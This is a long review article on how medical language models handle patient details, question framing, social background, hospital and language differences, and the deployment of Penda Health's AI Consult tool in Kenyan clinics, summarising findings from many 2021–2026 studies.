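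Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer implied that the treatment made the outcome higher, lower, no different or uncertain. The two answers in a pair agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

Framing therefore lowered agreement by about 4 percentage points, and it affected every model. But nearly a quarter of the answers disagreed even when the question had not changed. Some of those disagreements may be the judge's mistakes, but random variation still looks like a larger problem than framing in this test.

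The framing effect was stronger when the user persisted over several messages. The gap between repeated and reframed pairs was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points for four-message conversations. In these conversations, the user asks how effective (or ineffective) a treatment is, cites a friend and online testimonials, asks the model to confirm the conclusion, and thanks it for the advice. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no clear difference.

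Pairs of answers to reframed questions were almost as similar in overall wording and cited trials as pairs of answers to repeated questions, even when their conclusions differed. A clinician comparing two of these answers could easily miss the difference. The researchers chose the documents for this test. In ordinary use, if a system searches for evidence using the patient's own words, a leading question could also affect which trials it finds.

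### Patients' stated wishes

A patient's wishes should affect the advice whenever more than one option is medically reasonable. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether AI models' advice reflects those wishes, using two cases drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

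Each case ended with no stated preference or with one of twelve statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The statements came in opposing pairs on six subjects: independence, quality of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural or conventional remedies. Each of the four models made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu decided beforehand which way the rating should move.

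| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 63% |

In all 96 trials that included a statement of the patient's values, the model's output recorded that it had acknowledged them, but the ratings changed much less than this would suggest. The paper's text reports an average change of 3% to 7% of the maximum. This seems to be an error, because the paper's own index gives 13% to 27%. Even the higher figures understate the models' responsiveness, because the index assumes that a rating can move by 4 points, while one that starts at 2 can fall by only 1.

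No one judged how far each rating should have moved, so a small change could be correct. For example, someone with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever they think of natural remedies. The models also produced the ratings themselves and may use the scale differently, so their scores may not be comparable. The direction of change is better evidence that the models responded too little. Three of the four models did not shift their ratings in the expected direction for at least a quarter of the statements.

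The choice of model may affect recommendations more than what the patient says. When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude or Gemini rated theirs. No model's average rating moved that much after a patient stated a preference.

Basu also tried six ways of improving GPT-5.2's responses to the chest-discomfort case. Making the model score each option against the patient's values raised the number of statements with the expected effect from four out of eight to five, as did making it disclose its own leanings. This difference of one statement could easily be due to chance. Making the model list the patient's values before it reasoned slightly reduced the average change. A model can mention a fact without using it, as Hou and colleagues found with kidney results.

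### New findings and old estimates

A patient's condition can change within hours, so a model that helps throughout a hospital stay has to revise its earlier judgments. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the intensive-care records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. It made each estimate after the first twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment as well.

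The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Seeing its previous assessment made its estimate less accurate in 46.2% of 4,580 comparisons and more accurate in 30.3%, and raised the estimated risk by 9.5 percentage points on average. The average error rose in all eight models tested, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Zeng and Zhang repeated the test with a second group of 2,000 patients, this time having Qwen predict who would need drugs to support their blood pressure, and the results were almost the same.

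In real records, the patient's condition and the model's previous estimate change together, so the researchers ran two experiments to separate their effects. In the first, they kept the previous estimate fixed and changed the breathing measurements. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 25.6. The estimate failed to fall in 8% to 13% of cases with signs of improvement, depending on how strong the signs were, but failed to rise in fewer than 3% of cases with signs of worsening.

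Part of this difference arises because an estimate of 30%, for example, can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in that direction. The difference then reversed slightly for mild signs, but for strong signs, the share of available room used was still about 16 percentage points larger for worsening than for improvement. The model raised an alarm more readily than it dropped one, as with the drug warnings that Hou and colleagues studied.

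In the second experiment, the researchers kept the measurements the same but replaced the previous estimate with an invented one. Changing the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. The average error was 33 points when an extreme invented estimate pointed towards what later happened to the patient, and 59 points when it pointed the wrong way. An early mistake could therefore persist through a whole hospital stay, with each estimate influencing the next.

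Instructions did not solve the problem. Telling Qwen to start by assessing the current evidence slightly reduced the influence of the old estimate but did not improve accuracy. Warning it that the old estimate might be wrong or outdated added about 4 percentage points to the share of estimates that were worse than those made without any history.

A rule applied outside the model worked better. It used the estimate made with history only if the measurements had clearly moved in the same direction as history had shifted the estimate, and otherwise used the estimate made without history. Of the cases where history still changed the accuracy of the estimate, the share that got worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But the rule used the history-based estimate in only 5.6% of cases and was no more accurate overall than ignoring history. For this task, a hospital would do just as well leaving the model's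 old estimates out of its input.

Qwen was also poor at ranking patients by risk to begin with, scoring 0.545 where chance is 0.5. Both experiments tested only Qwen, and a stronger model might rely less on its earlier answers.

### Names, addresses and incomes

Social details are harder to test because some of them should affect part of the advice. In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven commercial chatbots to plan care for a five-year-old boy whose asthma kept waking him at night despite treatment. The boy was named either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington and lived in either Palo Alto, a wealthy city in California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. In March 2026, each chatbot wrote 20 plans for each of the four combinations of name and location, 560 in all.

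| Name and town | Money-related terms per 1,000 words | Plans that mention travel or distance | Plans that suggest a social worker or similar help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.0 | 68% | 28% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.9 | 67% | 46% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.7 | 99% | 71% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.5 | 100% | 78% |

The address had the larger effect, which was partly justified because a family in Indianola is likely to have a longer journey to a specialist. The name gives no information about insurance or transport, yet in Palo Alto, plans for DeShawn were 18 percentage points more likely to suggest a social worker or similar help. The name's effect on money-related terms is less certain, because the difference could have been due to chance when Liu and colleagues treated each chatbot's 20 plans as a single result.

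They found no difference in the referrals, but their measures could hardly have detected one. According to the scoring program, every plan named a leading hospital first, so the plans for all four versions of the boy got the maximum score. None of the main measures compared the drugs the plans recommended.

Liu and colleagues also found that 83% of the plans offered no practical support, such as transport or help with insurance, before treatment. They infer that the models identified obstacles without prioritising solutions. However, the prompt required four headings in a fixed order, with "Environmental and Social Interventions" last, so the chatbots may have been following instructions.

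In a larger study, the medical recommendations did change with patients' backgrounds. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

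The models recommended less of some kinds of care for disadvantaged groups and more of others. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. An unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, as can a missed scan. Omar and colleagues also tried correcting the bias with prompts, which reduced it in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

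The pattern also appears outside American models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication.

### When does planning for poverty become unequal care?

Ignoring poverty can be a contextual error. If the family in Indianola has no car, a plan that depends on monthly visits to a distant specialist will probably fail. Mentioning transport, insurance or a cheaper inhaler of the same kind makes the recommended treatment easier to get. In Omar and colleagues' study, by contrast, models recommended scans less often for low-income patients, although a low income does not make a head injury less likely to cause bleeding or a scan less likely to find it.

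A model can first work out what care the patient would need if money and distance were no obstacle, and then plan how to provide it. Income should rarely affect the first step, but it can greatly affect the second.

When a patient may struggle to pay for a scan, the model should still name it, explain what it could find, and mention the cost and any help with paying. Cost is a real harm, and a bill that a family would spend years paying off can raise the treatment threshold, just as a long journey can. A patient might sensibly refuse a scan with a small chance of finding anything. But that decision belongs to the patient, who can't make it if the model never mentions the scan.

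The model should also base its plan on what the family says about its circumstances, rather than guess them from a name or address. If it guesses, it may give advice about charity care to a well-off family called Washington and fail to mention it to a poor family called Miller in Palo Alto. Asking each family one question about transport and insurance would serve both better.

Some social facts are relevant to clinical decisions. A homeless patient may have nowhere to recover after a procedure, which is a reason to keep them in hospital longer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences Omar and colleagues found, but an individual recommendation might still be defensible.

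A hospital can check a model for unequal care by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's income. The hospital can then compare the recommended tests and treatments, which should normally match, separately from the practical support, which may differ.

### How one model can have both faults

| Study | What varied | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Age, kidney function, other conditions | Under-response |
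| Basu | The patient's stated wishes | Probably under-response |
| Zeng and Zhang | Breathing measurements | Some under-response to improvement |
| Zeng and Zhang | The model's previous estimate | Over-response |
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Gender and tone | Over-response |
| Yun and colleagues | Positive or negative wording | Over-response |
| Omar and colleagues | Income, race, housing, sexuality | Mostly over-response |
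| Liu and colleagues | The child's name | Over-response |

Some of these results come from the same model. Qwen3-8B sometimes failed to lower its estimate when a patient improved, yet changed it when only an invented number was different. In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings did not always move as expected when a patient stated a preference, and in another, its conclusions agreed less often when a question was reworded.

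A model can be sensitive to some details and not others. Qwen3-8B's estimates stayed the same when the researchers added neutral information, and moved by less than 1 point on average when they repeated information it already had. A model's response to a detail probably depends on how closely that detail and a given answer are associated in its training text, which is only a rough guide to clinical relevance. For example, warnings about tramadol often mention weak kidneys, so a model can still give the warning when a patient's kidney result is normal. Telling the model to pay more attention to the patient's details could therefore make it give more weight to the kidney result, but also to the patient's name or tone of voice.

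## Differences between hospitals, countries and languages

A hospital's circumstances can change the right answer as much as a patient's details can. Staff rarely type these circumstances into a model because everyone who works there already knows them.

### What differs between sites

Disease prevalence varies widely, even within one country. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four US health systems. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 2.2% of hospital visits at one and 7.1% at another. Even if an alarm were equally accurate at both, a larger share of its alerts would be false where sepsis is rarer.

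The available drugs and tests also vary. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that is correct in principle but useless to a rural clinic that doesn't have the drug. Agweyu and colleagues found this problem in some of AI Consult's advice. Advice to wait for a blood count may be sound if the laboratory takes an hour but dangerous if it takes two days.

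Guidelines set out what staff should do and often limit what they are allowed to do. In Rwanda, community health workers have little formal clinical training and follow a national step-by-step procedure for common illnesses, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a study protocol. An answer based on an American guideline could be medically sound but recommend something the workers' procedure does not allow.

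Staff training affects what advice a site can use. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care. Advice to consult a cardiologist is reasonable in a city hospital but doesn't help in a clinic without a physician.

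A model can also misinterpret a record that it has read correctly, because record-keeping habits vary. A blank allergy field may mean at one hospital that the patient has no allergies, and at another that nobody asked. Similarly, the abbreviation "MS" often means multiple sclerosis in a neurology clinic, but it can mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, on a cardiac ward.

Patients describe illness in local idioms, which a model may take literally. Models have also learned from much less medical text in most other languages than in English, and Mwaniki and colleagues note that models perform worse in African languages.

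### The Epic sepsis model

Most research on moving medical software between hospitals concerns older predictors, not language models. These predictors do one task, such as calculating a risk score, usually from images or structured data (vital signs, laboratory results and diagnosis codes stored in a record's fixed fields). The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's medical-record software.

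Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes to help staff catch sepsis early. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

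Part of this drop came from a change in the definition of sepsis rather than the change of hospital. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and even departments. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model can score well by detecting signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not useful to hospitals or patients.

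A later study compared nine hospitals in one network, which gives better evidence of the hospital's own effect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the study's results for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and highest at two where 4% to 5% did. The model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

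The sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals, so the local sepsis rate alone was not enough to work out how reliable its alerts would be. The earlier arithmetic on prevalence left out this variation by assuming that a test was equally accurate at both sites.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital could tune on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested the tuned version on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025 at four health systems. For each health system, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

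| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients flagged who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital still could not copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Because every site had tuned the model, the study can't show how it performs without tuning.

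The results also depend on how quickly a hospital runs a blood count. Without one, the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count result. These patients, whom the software did not help, made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The table includes them in its sepsis rates but not in its other figures.

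### A review of 171 studies

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked for the same problem across medicine. They reviewed 171 studies of AI tools that regulators had approved or that hospitals were already using. The studies covered 209,772 patients, and most of the tools analysed scans or other diagnostic tests. The literature search ended in January 2024.

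In studies where patients came from the same country or city as the tool's developers, the tools were right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3%. In studies of patients from elsewhere, the tools were right in 74.1% of cases and clinicians in 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These were different studies of different tools, so the fall of about 9 percentage points doesn't show what happens when the same tool is used somewhere new. But within each study, the clinicians and the tool judged the same cases, and the clinicians' accuracy was only 1 point lower in the second group. That makes harder cases a less likely explanation for the fall.

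Chen and colleagues argue that a tool which only matches clinicians could still be useful where specialists are scarce, though they warn that clinicians in poorly equipped hospitals may be a low standard to match. Their argument is reasonable, but there is very little evidence from poorer countries. Only about 5% of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income ones. In the lower-middle-income group, the tools were right in 76.7% of cases and clinicians in 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few studies, a real disadvantage could easily have gone undetected.

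They add that their results may not apply to language models. A sepsis predictor learns its weights from a few hospitals' records, whereas a general-purpose model learns from text written by people in many places and can read an explanation of local circumstances. This could make a general-purpose model easier to move to a new site, but only tests at several sites can show whether it is.

### A language model at two emergency departments

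Such tests are still rare, according to Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, compared language models with conventional predictors at two US academic centres, Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt. The task was to predict which patients sent home from the emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. About 1% of these patients did.

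The language model first read the visit's notes and structured data and summarized how ill the patient was. It then received the summary and the structured data, sometimes with examples of similar past patients and their outcomes, and answered yes or no. The researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the risk score. The conventional predictors had only the structured data.

| Centre | Visits | Returns with admission | Best conventional AUC | Commercial language model's AUC | Qwen3-8B's AUC |
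|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weill Cornell | 100,000 | 1,247 | 0.723 | 0.746 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.713 |
| Vanderbilt | 10,000 | 106 | 0.799 | 0.789 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.730 |

At Weill Cornell, Gemini beat the best conventional baseline by a small but statistically significant margin. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini only matched it. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the notes added little at Vanderbilt because its structured data already captured most of what predicts a return. Weill Cornell's structured data, they suggest, captured less, which left more for the model to find in the notes, such as how symptoms had changed during the visit. They have not tested this explanation directly.

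The study's own results only partly support this explanation. CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.723 on Weill Cornell's structured data and 0.720 on Vanderbilt's, which suggests the two centres' data were about equally informative. Only logistic regression, a simpler method, did much better at Vanderbilt (0.799, compared with 0.691 at Weill Cornell). The explanation could still be right, because CatBoost may have had too few cases to learn from at Vanderbilt.

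There are other possible explanations. The centres used different commercial models because each had its own purchasing and privacy rules. Vanderbilt's sample also had only 106 returns, so its result is imprecise. GPT-5 mini's true AUC could be anywhere from 0.18 below the baseline's to 0.07 above it.

Qwen3-8B allows a fairer comparison because both centres ran it. Its AUC differed by less than 0.02 between them, while that of the best conventional predictor differed by almost 0.08. Whether a language model improves on the local alternative may therefore depend more on how good that alternative is than on how well the model adapts to the site.

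Gemini's advantage at Weill Cornell also depended on local examples. Without any, it scored 0.703, worse than CatBoost. With examples of three past patients who had returned and three who had not, it scored 0.746. At Vanderbilt, adding examples did not consistently help.

The conventional predictors took less than three minutes to train and run on an ordinary processor. With the examples, Gemini processed about 17,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per visit. A hospital in Vanderbilt's position would therefore pay more for a language model and gain no accuracy, at least on this task.

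### Six psychiatric centres with similar results

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation. The researchers gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six psychiatric centres in different parts of China and asked for the most likely diagnosis. They ran the models in January 2025, and those models are now old. GPT-4 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus in 69.3% and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%. No model's accuracy differed significantly between centres.

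This doesn't contradict the emergency study, because Sun and colleagues compared each model's performance across centres, while Liu and colleagues compared language models with a local baseline. A model can perform equally well at two hospitals but improve on the local baseline at only one of them.

The tasks also differed in how much they depended on the site. In the psychiatric study, the notes contained most of the evidence for the diagnosis. Attending psychiatrists had written them, and all six centres recorded the mental-state examination in a standard format. Whether an emergency patient returns depends partly on things outside the notes, such as how readily the hospital admits people and whether another hospital is closer. The emergency study counted only returns within the same health system. Shah's distinction between models of biology and models of how hospitals run is imperfect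 but fits this contrast fairly well.

The psychiatric study also excluded some of the variation found in a working hospital. The researchers removed 2,896 of the original 12,819 records because they were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear. Differences in record-keeping would probably have mattered most in those cases. Some of the remaining notes named drugs such as lithium, a strong clue to bipolar disorder.

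An answer counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis made by the patient's own hospital. If one hospital's psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia more readily than another's, their notes might describe patients in a way that led the model to the same diagnosis. The model would then agree with both hospitals equally often, even if one of them was often wrong.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such tools may not need retraining for each site. That may be true for adult psychiatric inpatients with complete notes in Chinese, but accuracy varied with age. GPT-4 was right for 61.0% of patients aged 17 or under and 78.9% of those aged 60 or over, so a centre that mostly treats adolescents should expect lower accuracy than the overall average.

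### The same cases in English and Polish

Language usually changes along with everything else about a site, so its own effect is hard to measure. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, isolated this effect by giving six models the same 30 real patient cases in English and Polish. Professional translators prepared the two versions and checked that the meaning had not changed by translating the text back into the original language (back-translation).

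Physicians scored each answer out of 24. The score covered three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the tests needed to confirm them, the final diagnosis and whether the patient needed to be in hospital.

| Model | Points lost in Polish (of 24) | Correct final diagnosis, English | Correct final diagnosis, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 96.7% | 89.7% |
| Bielik | 0.4 | 56.7% | 46.4% |
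| OpenBioLLM | 2.8 | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Meditron3 | 4.6 | 70.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 5.0 | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.7 | 80.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-5's total score was the same in both languages. Its final diagnoses were slightly less accurate in Polish, but with only 30 cases, that could be due to chance. For the last four models, the difference in total score between the languages was statistically significant.

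A hospital that checked only the final diagnosis would have missed most of Qwen's problem. Qwen lost the most points in Polish, but its share of correct diagnoses fell by only 5 percentage points. It listed fewer plausible alternatives, justified them less well and planned worse tests. It correctly judged whether the patient needed hospital care in 93.3% of the English cases but only 76.7% of the Polish ones, though this difference too could be due to chance.

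Switching to Polish barely lowered the score of Bielik, a model built for that language, but Bielik averaged only about 11 points in either language, compared with 19 for the general-purpose GPT-5. On this evidence, a Polish clinic would do better with GPT-5 than with Bielik.

A model can score well in both languages and still give advice that doesn't suit the clinic. GPT-5 suggested about 19 tests per case in either language, at a typical cost of about 3,700 złoty at Warsaw prices for uninsured patients. In English, OpenBioLLM typically suggested three. Even where GPT-5's diagnosis was plausible and its tests were sufficient, it always suggested more than the minimum. A clinic with a small laboratory would have to work out which of the tests were necessary.

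### Questions written in Kenya and Rwanda

Translating a case does not change the diseases, drugs or staff it involves, so to test how a model handles differences in these, researchers need cases from the places where people will use it. AfriMed-QA was the first large set of African medical exam questions in English. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that models performed differently on AfriMed-QA's African questions than on questions based on US licensing exams. It suggests that this is partly due to differences in disease, in how patients present and in health facilities. But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so it can't show whether a model would suggest a drug that the clinic doesn't have.

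Rutunda and colleagues collected open questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts, who recorded them in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Five models and a group of local general practitioners and nurses answered the questions, and experts rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including understanding of the local context. In English, Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. All five models, which are now old, scored higher than the clinicians.

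Four of the models scored 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, and the fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. This comparison is less exact than the Polish one because the English and Kinyarwanda ratings covered different questions. The loss due to language could be smaller than 0.15 points if the Kinyarwanda questions were harder, or larger if they were easier.

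In Kenya, 145 nurses from three counties wrote cases from their own work. In July and August 2025, Mwaniki and colleagues gave 507 of these cases, in English, to GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers on a similar scale, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Measure (1 to 5) | Kenyan clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
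| Including all critical information | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |

The clinicians did better at taking account of local culture and resources, averaging 4.33, but o3 scored 4.86. Kenyan physicians thought these models' answers were suitable for Kenya, even though the models were trained mostly on text from richer countries.

The comparison has limits. All 51 clinicians were medical graduates, but just over half had less than a year's experience. They wrote their answers by hand in about 10 to 15 minutes. In the Rwandan study, the raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, and the same may have happened in Kenya. Both studies also excluded incomplete cases, so neither tested whether a model would detect that an important fact was missing.

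The Kenyan prompt also gave the models considerable help by instructing them to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, suit the advice to a community nurse there and use local guidelines where appropriate. The scores therefore measure what the models could do when given the country and the reader's job, not what they would have assumed without that information. The prompt did not specify which drugs or tests any particular clinic had, so even a highly rated answer could have recommended something the nurse's clinic could not provide.

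## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

Written test cases can show only what a model would advise. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used AI Consult, its decision-support tool built on GPT-4o, to study whether clinicians act on such advice and whether patients benefit. Penda's clinics are open day and night and have their own laboratories and pharmacies. Clinical officers see most patients, often without a senior colleague to consult.

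Penda has used two versions of the tool. Researchers have reviewed the safety of the first version and run two studies comparing clinicians with and without the second.

### Version 1: a button and four prompts

Penda introduced version 1 of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians could press a button in the electronic medical record and choose one of three prompts. They could use the longest to request several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the history. The second was for a paragraph of practical steps, and the third was for a management plan only. In September 2024, Penda added a fourth prompt for rating the clinician's notes.

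The software sent GPT-4o the chosen prompt and what the clinician had recorded so far, such as symptoms, vital signs, examination findings and test results. The answer appeared in a text box, and the clinician could use or ignore it. Penda had not yet added Kenyan guidelines to the model's input.

Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians used the button in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. The button's weakness as a safety device is that a clinician who has overlooked something has no particular reason to press it.

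### Version 2: automatic checks

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs in the background of every visit and checks the clinician's work at five stages. At each stage, the model receives the earlier information plus what the clinician has just added.

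| Check | New information | Red-alert example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and complaint | Age, sex, any recorded pregnancy, vital signs, main complaint | Headache and very high blood pressure in late pregnancy |
| Clinical notes | History and examination | A feverish child with a severe headache and no check for a stiff neck |
| Tests | Tests ordered and any results | A stool test for severe chest pain, and no heart tests |
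| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | A kidney infection recorded as a simple bladder infection |
| Treatment | Medicines and referrals | Only paracetamol for a severely dehydrated toddler |

The model returns one colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still keep the original plan.

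Penda found it difficult to decide when the software should run its checks. It first considered running them when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The software now runs a check when the clinician finishes typing in a field and moves to another. Answers take less than three seconds on average, and Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models partly for its speed.

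Each check starts a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier advice. This avoids the problem Zeng and Zhang found in intensive care, where a model's old estimates distorted its new ones. It may also explain one clinician's complaint that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

### How Kenyan practice enters the instructions

The system prompt for every check tells GPT-4o that it is supporting clinical officers in Nairobi. The instructions on tests tell it not to mark down a clinician for omitting tests that only a larger facility would normally do. Those on diagnosis tell it to consider local diseases without giving too much weight to tropical ones.

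The treatment instructions cite guidance from Kenya's health ministry and the World Health Organization but include only a few specific rules. They give fluid volumes for dehydrated children and the preferred antibiotics for urinary infections in Kenya. They also note that Zefcolin, which sounds like one of those antibiotics, is a cough syrup. For most other treatments, the model has to recall the guidelines from its training. One clinician reported problems with the model's advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and asked Penda to add the Kenyan guidelines.

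Penda added other details after seeing the tool in use. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take. In the instructions that Korom and colleagues published, blood pressure is not expected for children under 12.

Those instructions still do not list the drugs in the clinic's pharmacy or give a normal range for oxygen saturation at Nairobi's altitude. They also contradict themselves on patients with breathing complaints but no recorded breathing rate, calling for a yellow alert in one place and a red one in another.

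### The safety review of version 1

Agweyu and colleagues randomly sampled 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had used the longest prompt. Penda recruited 30 Kenyan doctors, who compared the clinician's first notes, the tool's answer and the final notes. The doctors found a safety concern in the first notes of 547 visits (37%), most often an unsuitable medicine.

The doctors judged that 1,455 of the tool's answers (99%) fully or mostly followed local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful advice in 115 answers (7.8%), with major concerns about 37 of them. Only 14 answers fell short of the guideline standard, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful answers met it. An answer can mostly follow the guidelines and still recommend the wrong drug.

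Fifty answers contained invented or inaccurate information. In 14 of these, the model misread an abbreviation or a drug name, as it did with "FGC". Eight others contradicted the clinician's notes, and eight misinterpreted a measurement.

The final notes reflected 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, 25 fully and 42 partly. Penda's staff checked the follow-up records and found no patient harmed by the advice.

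Clinicians acted on about a quarter of the tool's helpful advice, compared with 58% of its harmful advice. In 118 visits, they used helpful advice to remove or reduce a risk in their first notes. In another 362, they left the risk in place although the tool had given helpful guidance.

Part of that gap may come from how the reviewers defined harmful advice. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice without changing the plan, whereas following a warning requires a change. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool made care safer overall.

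### Why the context ratings were high

The reviewers also judged whether each answer suited the patient's culture, finances and available resources, and found a problem in only seven. But in 1,153 visits (78%), they found no constraint in the record that required the model to adapt, so it could hardly fail even if it knew little about Kenya. It adapted fully in 309 (98%) of the remaining 316 visits.

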